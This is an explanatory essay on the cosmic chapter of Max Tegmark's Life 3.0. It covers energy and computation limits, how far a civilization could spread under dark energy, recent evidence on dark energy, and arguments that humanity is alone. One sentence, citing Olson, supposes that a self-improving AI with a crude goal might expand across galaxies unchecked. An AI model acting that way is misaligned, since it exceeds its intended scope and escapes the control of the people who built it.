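# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0 on settling the cosmos, alien civilizations and cooperation across space

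## The cosmic chapter of Life 3.0 and its assumptions

*Life 3.0*, by Max Tegmark, is a popular book about what artificial intelligence could mean for the future of life, published by Knopf in August 2017. Tegmark is a Swedish-born cosmologist who teaches physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that set out to bring AI-safety research into the mainstream. Most of the book concerns the coming decades or, at the outside, the next 10,000 years. Chapter 6, "Our Cosmic Endowment", covers the billions of years after that, and in it Tegmark works out how much of the universe life could use if only the laws of physics limited it.

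The book's title comes from Tegmark's classification of life, which he defines as any process that can maintain its complexity and copy itself. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution shapes both their bodies (the "hardware") and the rules by which they respond to their surroundings (the "software"). Humans are Life 2.0 because they can rewrite much of their software, for example by learning French or calculus, but are largely stuck with the bodies they evolved. Life 3.0 would redesign both, and the obvious candidate is an advanced AI. Tegmark grants that the boundaries are fuzzy, since pacemakers and artificial knees might make humans Life 2.1.

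### Basic concepts

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, a definition broad enough to cover machines. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. An intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, might produce it. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

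A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about ten trillion kilometres, and nothing travels through space faster than light. The Big Bang took place 13.8 billion years ago, so light has had time to reach Earth only from a limited region of space, which astronomers call the observable universe. Tegmark calls it "our Universe" and estimates that it contains about 10^78 atoms; space probably continues beyond it. Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion of space speed up. It makes up about 70% of the universe's contents, and nobody knows what it is. Because it carries distant galaxies away ever faster, even a traveller moving at the speed of light could reach only a finite number of them.

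### The chapter's method

Tegmark begins by claiming that the distant future of life is in some ways easier to analyse than the near future. The next century depends on inventions and decisions that nobody can foresee, while the final limits on life depend on physics, much of which is already known. If the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang were compressed into a week, the next 10,000 years would last less than half a second. The details of how an intelligence explosion unfolds should therefore not affect these limits.

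Much of the chapter rests on Tegmark's assumption that, after an intelligence explosion, technology advances quickly and then levels off at the highest level physics allows. He reasons that almost any goal, whether knowledge, long life or interesting experiences, takes resources, so a civilization with goals has an incentive to get as much as possible out of what it has. Once its technology can improve no further, it can do more only by acquiring more resources.

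Tegmark admits that future life might not be ambitious and might settle into something like endless television. He answers that natural selection would operate on a cosmic scale. If life starts independently in several places, the ambitious civilizations take over an ever larger share of space while the unambitious ones stay small, until nearly all life is ambitious. This argument requires several civilizations, but later in the chapter Tegmark argues that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe. Selection may still favour expanding civilizations across a much larger cosmos, but it puts no pressure on a civilization without rivals. For such a civilization, only the argument from resources is left.

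Tegmark argues that a civilization at the technological limit needs mainly one resource, baryonic matter, meaning atoms and the particles that make them up. (There is about six times as much dark matter, but it passes straight through planets, and he leaves open whether anyone could ever collect it.) Habitats, computers and living bodies are all made of the same particles in different arrangements, and matter can also fuel the rearranging. 99.999999% of the Earth's matter lies outside the biosphere. Using all of it would give life a hundred million times more matter, and using the whole Solar System, including the Sun, would multiply that by another million. To grow further, life would have to expand to other stars.

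### How much energy matter holds

Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the energy in a mass m, where c is the speed of light. Tegmark rates every power source by the share of its fuel's mass that it converts into usable energy.

| Method | Share of mass turned into usable energy |
|---|---|
| Digesting a candy bar | 0.00000001% |
| Burning gasoline | 0.00000005% |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.08% |
| Dyson sphere, until the Sun dies | 0.08% |
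| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% |
| Slowing down a spinning black hole | 29% |
| Dyson sphere around a quasar | 42% |
| Sphalerizer | "50%?" |
| Letting a black hole evaporate | 90%, but far too slow |

A Dyson sphere is a shell, or a swarm of orbiting habitats, that surrounds a star and catches all its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 and proposed taking Jupiter apart for the material. The sphere would supply about a trillion times more energy than humanity uses today, but still only a small fraction of the energy that E = mc² gives for the Sun's mass. Fusion releases only 0.7% of the mass of the hydrogen it consumes, and the Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, so it will convert about 0.08% of its mass to energy over its normal lifetime.

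Black holes do much better. Gas spiralling towards one speeds up, its atoms collide, and the hot disk gives off enormous amounts of radiation. Astronomers call this a quasar when it happens around the giant black hole at a galaxy's centre. A sphere built at a safe distance could collect the radiation. If the hole spins as fast as physics permits, the yield is 1 − 1/√3, or about 42% of the mass falling in. The hole's spin is a second source of energy. An object thrown in at the right angle can break in two just outside the hole, so that one piece falls in and the other flies out with more energy than the whole object had at the start. Repeating this until the hole stops spinning extracts up to 29% of its mass as energy. Used one after the other, the two methods would turn about 59% of the incoming gas into energy.

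The sphalerizer is a hypothetical power plant that Tegmark invented. The standard model of particle physics allows nine quarks to turn into three much lighter particles through a short-lived state called a sphaleron, and the lost mass becomes energy. A sphalerizer would squeeze ordinary matter to a couple of quadrillion degrees, let this process happen, and then let the material expand and cool. Tegmark argues that the same process took place in the early universe and turned almost 100% of the matter into energy. His table nevertheless lists the efficiency as "50%?", because nobody has worked out how large the machine must be to keep light and neutrinos from leaking away during compression. The sphalerizer is the least certain power plant in the chapter, but dropping it would change little, since the quasar figure alone is sixty times that of fusion.

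### How much matter can compute

The computing limits come from Seth Lloyd, a quantum-computing researcher at MIT. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. A logical operation moves a bit between two clearly distinguishable states, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change. An operation that takes time Δt needs an average energy of at least πħ/2Δt, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so faster operations need more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Spreading the energy over more processors does not raise this limit, because each then runs proportionally slower. If the whole kilogram counts as energy, E is about 9 × 10^16 joules and the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

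Tegmark adds Lloyd's limit on memory, about 10^31 bits, and concedes that a computer at these limits would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. A tamer design would store one bit per atom and send signals between atoms as electromagnetic radiation. It would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations per second, which he puts at 31 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the processor in his own computer. He puts the ultimate version only 36 orders above that computer. These figures are inconsistent because they place the two designs five orders apart, when the difference is ten. The chapter's closing summary gives a consistent range of 31 to 41. The book is the better source for checking the numbers, because the excerpt in Discover magazine, Tegmark's *Our Next Billion Years*, has the exponents printed flat, so that 10^50 appears as 1050. The excerpt also misspells "sphalerizer" as "sphaelerizer".

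Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the ceiling, however ingenious the designers. Tegmark remarks that computers would reach it in a couple of centuries if their power kept doubling every couple of years. Lloyd saw no particular reason for that trend to last and called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

Jordan (2017) also raised a doubt about the theory. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, he constructed theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He concluded that energy alone does not cap speed, and that a cap requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives the same limit as Lloyd's, and adds that quantum computers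 reach it if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their logic gates. The dispute matters little for Tegmark's purposes, because if Lloyd's figure is wrong in the way Jordan describes, the true ceiling is higher.

### The stakes in human lives

Tegmark uses these limits to estimate how many lives the cosmos could support. A human brain runs on about thirteen watts, and over a hundred years it uses the energy contained in half a milligram of matter, less than a grain of sugar. He infers from Lloyd's work that a simulated brain could be a quadrillion (10^15) times more efficient. One grain could then power a simulation of every human life so far, plus thousands of times more people. All the matter within reach could support more than 10^69 simulated lives.

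Tegmark counts about 10^76 protons and neutrons within reach at the speed of light. Half a milligram contains about 3 × 10^20 of them, so at the efficiency of a living brain they could support about 3 × 10^55 lives. The assumed gain in efficiency supplies the other fifteen orders of magnitude. That gain depends on how the computing is arranged. In a note, Tegmark says that n processors sharing an energy E can perform at most 2√(ETn/h) operations in time T, where h is Planck's constant. He takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the estimate that a hundred-year life needs about 10^27 operations. A single processor running for a hundred years would need about 5 × 10^10 joules to perform them, slightly more than a real brain uses. Cutting that energy by a factor of a quadrillion takes roughly 10^15 processors working in parallel.

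The note also treats this energy as if each operation used it up. Lloyd's limit concerns the energy a computer must have available while it works, and Lloyd points out that some operations need not, in principle, turn any of it into waste heat. Only erasing information unavoidably does so. The 10^69 is therefore a rough figure, and it could be too low as well as too high.

Bostrom's estimate, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was 10^58 lives, based on more cautious assumptions about energy efficiency. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred billion. Tegmark does not think the choice between them matters much, because either number is huge and so is the responsibility not to waste the opportunity. But the number implies that responsibility only if the simulated people have experiences and their lives are good. Tegmark himself says it is controversial which future information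 processing would be conscious. Bostrom stresses that the lives must be good, and Tegmark quotes him with approval.

### Physics without engineering

Reviewing the book in New Left Review, Leonardo Impett objects to Tegmark's whole approach. He writes that Tegmark makes a broad case that superintelligence is likely but "has no time for the computer engineer's practical difficulties" in building it, and treats the laws of physics as the only limit on ambition. Impett calls Dyson spheres, black-hole power plants and laser-driven spacecraft "fancies" that physicists are good at reeling off.

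Impett also disputes Tegmark's claim that intelligence needs no body. Tegmark bases this claim on the fact that any general-purpose computer can in principle run any computation. Impett replies that the claim does not follow, and that many AI researchers would doubt whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia without touching anything in it. If he is right, the intelligence explosion that opens chapter 6 may be harder to set off than Tegmark supposes.

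The chapter implies a reply to the complaint about engineering. Tegmark is asking for upper bounds, and one can know that a quasar yields at most 42% without knowing how to build anything around it. He calls his limits "a lower bound on the possibilities" because they assume present-day physics, and later discoveries might raise them.

Tegmark does address some engineering. He examines the black-hole power plant on Impett's list, which Stephen Hawking proposed, and finds it inadequate. A large black hole evaporates too slowly to be useful. One small enough to evaporate quickly would be a thousand times smaller than a proton, and forcing protons into it would take more energy than it would release.

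The reply works less well where Tegmark goes beyond stating physical limits and predicts that life will reach them. He writes that life as keen on pushing limits as today's humans will develop the technology to do so, "because it can". Impett's objection has force against this forecast, even though it is conditional, because a machine can be consistent with every law of physics and still be one that nobody, however intelligent, manages to build or keep running. Tegmark offers little against that possibility beyond Lloyd's optimism that practical limits lie fairly close to the ultimate ones.

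## One civilization spreads out: how far and how fast

On the largest scales, dark energy limits how much matter a civilization can gather. Tegmark compares a traveller heading for a distant galaxy to someone running for a train that is accelerating away. The runner can catch it only by starting close enough, because the train soon moves faster than anyone can run. Tegmark estimates that life from Earth could reach at most 10 billion of the roughly 200 billion galaxies visible from here. Anything now more than about 17 billion light-years away is permanently out of reach.

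### Where the edge lies

Cosmologists describe the expansion by a scale factor a(t), which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between galaxies have doubled. In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt. On a map of the galaxies as they stand today, this counts as only c dt/a(t), because the map has stretched. The farthest galaxy that light leaving now can ever reach therefore lies at a distance of

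∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

This total would grow without limit if space expanded at a steady rate, but accelerating expansion keeps it finite. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculated the limit for the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps a constant density and distances eventually double every 12 billion years. If distances already doubled at that rate, light would cross about 8.7 billion light-years of today's map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, so the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years. The expansion has not yet settled into that pattern, and Ord's exact figure is 16.5 billion light-years.

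The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, because the regions whose light reaches us now have moved much farther away since emitting it. The reachable share is (17/46)³, or about 5%, so 95% of the galaxies are out of reach. Tegmark's counts, 10 billion reachable galaxies out of 200 billion, also give 5%, yet he writes that 98% are out of reach. The 98% figure fits a comparison with a larger volume. Ord explains that an observer who waited forever would receive light from regions up to 62.9 billion light-years away, and the reachable region is about 2% of that volume. Ord counts more galaxies than Tegmark does, roughly 20 billion reachable out of 400 billion, but the reachable share is still 5%.

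Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away recede faster than light. Ord also points out that, contrary to a common belief, light can still reach the nearer ones, because the expansion of the space behind it carries it outward too.

The region shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year, as its edge moves inward by about a light-year and about three galaxies pass out of reach. A delay of 50 million years would shrink it by 1%, and a delay of a billion years by about 20%. Ord concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it makes the venture even slightly safer or the ships even slightly faster.

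### Sails, seed probes and expanders

Tegmark starts from a spacecraft that the physicist Robert Forward designed in 1984. A huge solar-powered laser pushes the craft by shining on its vast, extremely lightweight mirrored sail. To brake, the craft releases the outer part of the sail, which reflects the laser beam back at the craft. Forward calculated that people could reach Alpha Centauri, four light-years away, in 40 years.

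The trip takes far fewer resources if the sail carries no people. In Tegmark's version it carries a seed probe, a small robot that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds a settlement from local matter. The probe doesn't need to carry the plans, because it can build an antenna and receive detailed instructions from home by radio. It then builds lasers to launch more probes. Humans could follow as data. The machines could use about two gigabytes of DNA data to grow a baby, then raise it. They might also assemble an adult with memories scanned on Earth. Tegmark calls bringing humans "easy" once a superintelligence has settled the place, provided people have managed to give it that goal. This is a large claim for the adult version, and his only argument for it is that people consist of quarks and electrons, which a sufficiently capable machine could arrange.

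Suppose a probe crosses the 10 light-years to the next star in 20 years and then spends 10 years building. The frontier advances 10 light-years every 30 years, a third of the speed of light. A civilization that expands at speed v gets v/c times as far as light would, so the number of galaxies it settles scales as (v/c)³. At a third of light speed, it settles 1/27 of the maximum, about 370 million galaxies. By the same rule, 1% more speed brings about 3% more galaxies. Given Ord's figures on delay, a civilization could therefore spend about 150 million years making its ships 1% faster and still settle as many galaxies as if it had left immediately.

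The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because its probes stop every 10 light-years. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, and a ten-year stop hardly matters on such a journey. Ord expects the average speed over long distances to be close to the top speed. If so, these probes, which cruise at half the speed of light, would settle an eighth of the maximum, or 1.25 billion galaxies. But Forward's crewed mission averages only a tenth of light speed, which would yield a thousandth of the maximum, or 10 million galaxies. A laser beam also spreads as it travels, so a braking method that works four light-years from home may not work four million light-years away.

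In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, proposed craft called "expanders" that fly outward in every direction without stopping. They scoop up thin gas for fuel and raw material, and they copy themselves in flight so that the sphere of craft does not thin out as it grows. At set intervals they build seed probes, which slow down and settle the region while the expanders fly on. The frontier therefore moves at the speed of the expanders, however long settling takes.

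In Olson's model, a civilization that sets out at time t′ has by time t settled a volume of

V = (4π/3) (∫ v dt / a(t))³.

This is the integral for light with v in place of c, and the cube in Tegmark's rule comes from it. Olson's model places such civilizations at random in space and lets their spheres grow until they meet. Fast expanders end up with most of space even when slow ones are more common. A later paper using the model, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), assumes that all ambitious civilizations travel at about the highest practical speed and treats that speed as unknown.

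Olson calls the model's assumptions about technology aggressive. The expanders might run on tiny black holes, for instance, and the model needs major changes if no craft can sustain such speeds while copying itself. Olson notes that expansion could also start by accident if people switch on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and the AI has no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. Tegmark mentions one method that could outpace even the expanders, a radio message that tricks distant civilizations into doing the settling themselves.

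### A single launch from home

The cube rule holds only if the craft keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. A coasting craft slows down because its momentum falls as space expands. One launched at half the speed of light drops to 28% of light speed by the time cosmic distances have doubled. Holding the speed takes either continuous thrust, as with the expanders, or regular stops to accelerate again.

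Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose launching every probe from the Solar System. In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson sphere of solar collectors. Each new collector powers further mining, so the job takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns or lasers then launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. They argue that a distant galaxy is about as easy to reach as a near one, because the probe only has to coast for longer, and that hopping from star to star wastes time. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a 30-gram "replicator" that builds everything else on arrival.

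The table gives their results, with distances converted from parsecs. For comparison, the fourth column shows how far the same craft would get if it never slowed down, calculated by multiplying Ord's 16.5 billion light-years by the launch speed.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Farthest distance, coasting | Farthest distance, constant speed | Galaxies reached by coasting |
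|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.3 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 billion light-years | 13.2 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 billion light-years | 16.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

At half the speed of light, coasting halves the distance a probe can reach, which cuts the number of galaxies within reach to about an eighth. The reduction is much smaller at 99% of the speed of light, but those probes need antimatter, and intergalactic dust would destroy so many that Armstrong and Sandberg assume 40 are sent to each galaxy.

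The "six hours" of their title is how long the Sun would need to power the most energy-intensive of the three launches, allowing for losses in the collectors and guns. That figure assumes a 30-gram replicator, a weight they estimate from nature, where a one-gram acorn can build an oak. With a 500-ton replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, the same launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. The launch would therefore remain feasible in energy terms even if the replicator were far heavier than they estimate, and durability may be the harder requirement. A probe aimed at the farther galaxies has to start working after billions of years in flight, while one that travels from galaxy to galaxy has to last only millions of years at a time. Data storage is less of a problem. Armstrong and Sandberg reckon that a gram of diamond could hold all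 the world's data, so their probes wouldn't need the radio instructions Tegmark describes.

Their main purpose was to sharpen the puzzle of why nobody from another galaxy has already arrived here.

### How dark energy breaks up a settled region

Dark energy will keep carrying distant galaxies apart even after a civilization settles them. Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but the gaps between clusters will grow until not even light can cross them. Ord calculates that the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that include the Milky Way, will lose contact with all others in about 150 billion years, and that other groups will become isolated at around the same time. According to Tegmark, a civilization spread over billions of galaxies would split into pieces that can never communicate again, the largest of them clusters of about a thousand galaxies. Ord sees an advantage in this isolation,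 because a war or disaster in one piece could no longer spread to the rest.

A civilization that wanted to keep more of itself together could move matter inward before the expansion of space puts it out of reach. Ord's figures give a generous upper limit of about 2 billion galaxies, the number within about 8.2 billion light-years. That distance is half the radius of the reachable region, and nothing that travels farther can return. Moving the galaxies would use up some of their mass, so the civilization would end up with less. Olson mentions a more drastic possibility, arranging matter so that a region of space stops expanding. Tegmark also suggests wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant places. They would keep the civilization's parts in touch without moving any galaxies, but nobody has ever observed one.

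Tegmark's remaining suggestion is to use the outlying galaxies before giving them up. Machines there would turn matter into energy, use it for computation and send the answers home before contact ended. The same limit of 8.2 billion light-years applies, because a craft has to get there and its signal has to reach home.

Ord sees a problem with the timing. The minimum energy needed to erase information falls in proportion to the temperature, and space cools as it expands. Results from the outlying galaxies must be sent home within about 150 billion years, when the background radiation will be some 6,000 times colder than today. A civilization that waits 500 billion years could compute at temperatures roughly a billion times lower still. A billion outlying galaxies might then contribute only about as much as one home galaxy whose resources were saved until that time. Ord treats the gain from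 waiting as an upper limit, since hardware may not work reliably in such cold, and notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting helps at all. If they are right, or if the civilization is impatient, the outlying galaxies are worth far more.

### If dark energy changes

All these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays constant, which Tegmark flags as a loophole. Physicists describe dark energy's behavior using w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant density means w = −1. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out as space expands, but the expansion still accelerates, and the reachable region is larger but still finite. Changing w from −1 to −0.9 moves the edge of that region from 16.5 to about 19.4 billion light-years away, which adds roughly 60% to the number of galaxies within it.

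Ord also considers values of w outside this range. If w stays above −1/3, the acceleration stops and the reachable region has no edge. Resources might still be limited, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilizations would claim some of the rest. If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

The strongest evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 the DESI team combined a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with other measurements, and the results favoured dark energy that is now weakening. Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, put the strength of this preference at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which measurements were combined. Physicists require 5 sigma for a discovery, and many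 3-sigma results have disappeared as more data came in.

*Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) traced the preference for changing dark energy to relatively nearby supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness astronomers use to measure distance. Without those supernovae, constant dark energy fitted the data. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a newer result had also moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

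Other findings from 2026 also suggest that dark energy changes over time. Ferté (2026) presented distance measurements from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, that disagree with a constant dark energy at 3.2 sigma. These measurements include supernovae from the catalogue that the 2025 review questioned, so they are not fully independent evidence. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae that also favours change. The Dark Energy Survey's final results, released in November, do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

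In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical suggestion that the universe's expansion is not accelerating. That would remove the main reason for thinking there is a limit to how far a civilization can reach. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) called the Yonsei claim a false alarm, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, also reported that the expansion is still accelerating.

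Better data are coming. DESI has finished a map of more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and its scientists are using it to test the earlier hint, according to Particle.news' *DESI Unveils Final Five-Year 3D Map of the Universe*. Europe's Euclid space telescope released its first main set of data in November 2026, but *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) gives June 2027 as the scheduled date for the products needed for cosmology.

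In the book, Tegmark bets 40% on endless expansion, 9% on an eventual collapse, 1% on a Big Rip and 50% on none of these. So even in 2017 he gave less than even odds to the kind of future in which his estimate of 10 billion reachable galaxies could be right. If dark energy is weakening, that estimate is probably too low, unless the weakening ends in a collapse that limits how long travellers have. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes collapse as a remote possibility. Measurements may not resolve this soon, because DESI's map covers the past 11 billion years, while light setting out today would need about 30 billion years to reach even half of the galaxies within its range.

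## Nobody else is there: the argument that we are alone

Estimates of how many galaxies life from Earth could settle assume that nobody else gets to them first. Tegmark expects no competition, because he thinks humanity is probably the only technological life in the observable universe. He already held this view in *We're Not Insignificant After All* (2007), his answer when the website Edge asked its contributors what they were optimistic about. He wrote that astronomy had made him feel less and less significant until he came to believe that advanced life is very rare but could grow enormously.

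The essay starts from a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked about alien civilizations in 1950: "Where are they?" Many solar systems are billions of years older than ours, so if civilizations often arise, some have had a vast head start. Life could arise in many places, yet we see no sign of it, a puzzle now known as the Fermi paradox. Tegmark guessed that no other life in the observable universe had built telescopes. If so, the galaxies are beautiful only to us, which makes Earth "the most significant place in our observable universe". Ten years later, the book added an argument from probability.

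### The distance argument

When Tegmark asks lecture audiences whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the observable universe, almost everyone raises a hand. They usually reason that the universe is so big that there must be life somewhere. But the number of planets can't answer the question unless we also know the odds of intelligence developing on each one. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, puts the number of rocky planets where intelligence could develop at about 10^21. If the chance on each planet is 10^-100, humanity is effectively alone.

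Humanity's own existence doesn't show that the odds are good, either. Bostrom (2008) explains in *Where Are They?* that all observers find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens on most suitable planets or on one in a million billion. Earth is therefore not a randomly chosen planet.

Because these odds are unknown, Tegmark argues, so is the distance to the nearest civilization. In metres, that distance is roughly a 1 followed by some number of zeros, and he thinks the number of zeros could reasonably be 21, 22, 23 and so on, up to 100, 101, 102 or more. It is unlikely to be much below 21, which corresponds to the edge of our galaxy, because the galaxy would then hold so many advanced civilizations that we would probably have noticed. The edge of the observable universe is about 10^26 metres away, so the distance to a neighbour beyond our galaxy but inside the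 observable universe would have between 22 and 26 zeros. Few of the possible numbers fall in that range. Tegmark concludes that we are probably alone, but grants that this is a minority view and that he may be wrong.

He doesn't say how probable, but if every whole number from 21 to 102 is equally likely, six of the 82 possibilities (21 to 26) put the neighbour inside the observable universe, a chance of about 7%. If the range stops at 30, the chance is six in ten, or 60%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the range and on giving every number the same weight. The lower end matters much less. If astronomers could have missed aliens as close as 10^17 metres, about ten light-years, then ten of 86 possibilities fall inside the observable universe, which raises the chance only to 12%.

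Lacki objects that Tegmark's range has no proper endpoint. Physics allows at most about e^(3×10^122) arrangements of the observable universe, so the chance of intelligence on a planet might be as low as one in 10^(10^122). Treating every exponent from 0 to 10^122 as equally likely gives a probability of about 10^-122 that the observable universe contains aliens. No evidence could ever persuade someone who started from that probability that aliens exist, because fraud or hallucination would always be a likelier explanation.

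Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If there are n independent conditions and each has a 50% chance of holding, they all hold with probability 2^-n, which is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and one in 10^30 for a hundred. Lacki spreads belief roughly evenly over the order of magnitude of n, because optimists and pessimists disagree about it. (For a probability P, the even spread is over ln(1 − ln P).) This gives extremely small chances much less weight. With a lower limit taken from the number of possible genomes, he finds an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. Other assumptions give anything from 1.4% to 47%, so we are more likely to be alone on all of these estimates, though only slightly on the highest.

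### Spreading uncertainty through the Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake broke the question into seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, is the product of seven factors: the yearly rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the share of those planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligent life, the share of intelligent civilizations that we could detect, and the number of years for which they stay detectable. People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor.

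Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that multiplying single best guesses creates the paradox. In their toy example, the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

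Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation. The origin of life is by far the least certain factor. Estimates of how much of a planet could host the right chemistry differ by 20 orders of magnitude or more, and the rate of that chemistry is even less certain, because the odds of assembling a working molecule by chance fall exponentially with its length. They centred this factor on a generous value, one origin of life per habitable planet, and gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The median result was 0.32 civilizations in the galaxy, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled the average up to 27 million.

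Before taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The table shows how different kinds of evidence change those figures.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
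| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has permanently settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

We have learned very little so far from listening for signals. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence that we are alone, but only if civilizations can cross interstellar space and some choose to.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning has the same broad outline as Tegmark's. They improve on it by giving chemical reasons for the width of their range, but their answer still depends on that width. By a rough calculation, the 38% would fall to about 10% if the uncertainty about the origin of life had a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50. In his online summary of the paper, Sandberg accepts the label "armchair astrobiology" and calls the result a statement about knowledge, not a measurement.

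### Crowded or nearly empty

Another argument for a similar conclusion is based on the balance between civilizations that appear and civilizations that die out. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) brought it to a wider readership with an analogy from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. If someone pours an unknown chemical into many beakers of water, one would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. For it to dissolve in about half, the beakers' slightly different temperatures would have to lie right around the point where the outcome changes.

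Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, apply this to planets. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Let λ be the rate at which civilizations arise on an empty site, divided by the rate at which they vanish from an occupied one. When births and deaths balance, the share of sites with a civilization is

F = λ / (1 + λ).

Civilizations occupy 99.9% of the sites if λ is 1,000 and 0.1% if λ is 0.001. The fraction of sites occupied, F, lies between 9% and 91% only if λ is within a factor of ten of 1, but λ is uncertain by many factors of ten.

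Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full cosmos because we see no sign of one and because Earth had no technological civilization for most of its history. So either λ is tiny or it happens to fall in the narrow band where searches could succeed. Current surveys cover 1,000 to 10,000 stars, so F must be well above one in 10,000 for them to succeed. If λ were 10^-30, even a search of every star in the galaxy would have only a 10^-19 chance of finding anyone.

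The weak point is again the lower end of the range. The searchers' band of four orders of magnitude is narrow if λ could be as low as 10^-100, but it covers half the range if λ can't be below 10^-8. Kipping and Lewis find it hard to imagine how anyone could establish such a lower limit without detecting aliens.

The beaker analogy is also open to doubt because planets differ far more than beakers of water do. Kipping and Lewis reply that there is no particular reason for even a wide variety of conditions to straddle the tipping point. That is fair if the variety is small compared with our ignorance, but if the odds of life differ between planets by dozens of orders of magnitude, a mixed outcome needs no fine-tuning. They also stress that their pessimism does not extend to simple life, because a galaxy full of microbes would fit everything astronomers have seen.

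### Would we have noticed?

Some people tell Tegmark that the galaxy is full of intelligent life that we haven't noticed. In one version, which the astronomer John Ball called the zoo hypothesis, aliens know about us and deliberately hide. In another, they have no interest in settling space or building anything large enough for us to see. Tegmark replies that both explanations underestimate how much civilizations would differ. Almost any goal gives a civilization a reason to gather resources, and we would notice even one that openly settled everything it could.

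Bostrom adds that a civilization content to stay at home might change its mind after 50,000 years, a delay too short to matter. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Self-destruction has the same problem as hiding. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would hardly help to explain the silence, because the remaining 1% could still fill the sky.

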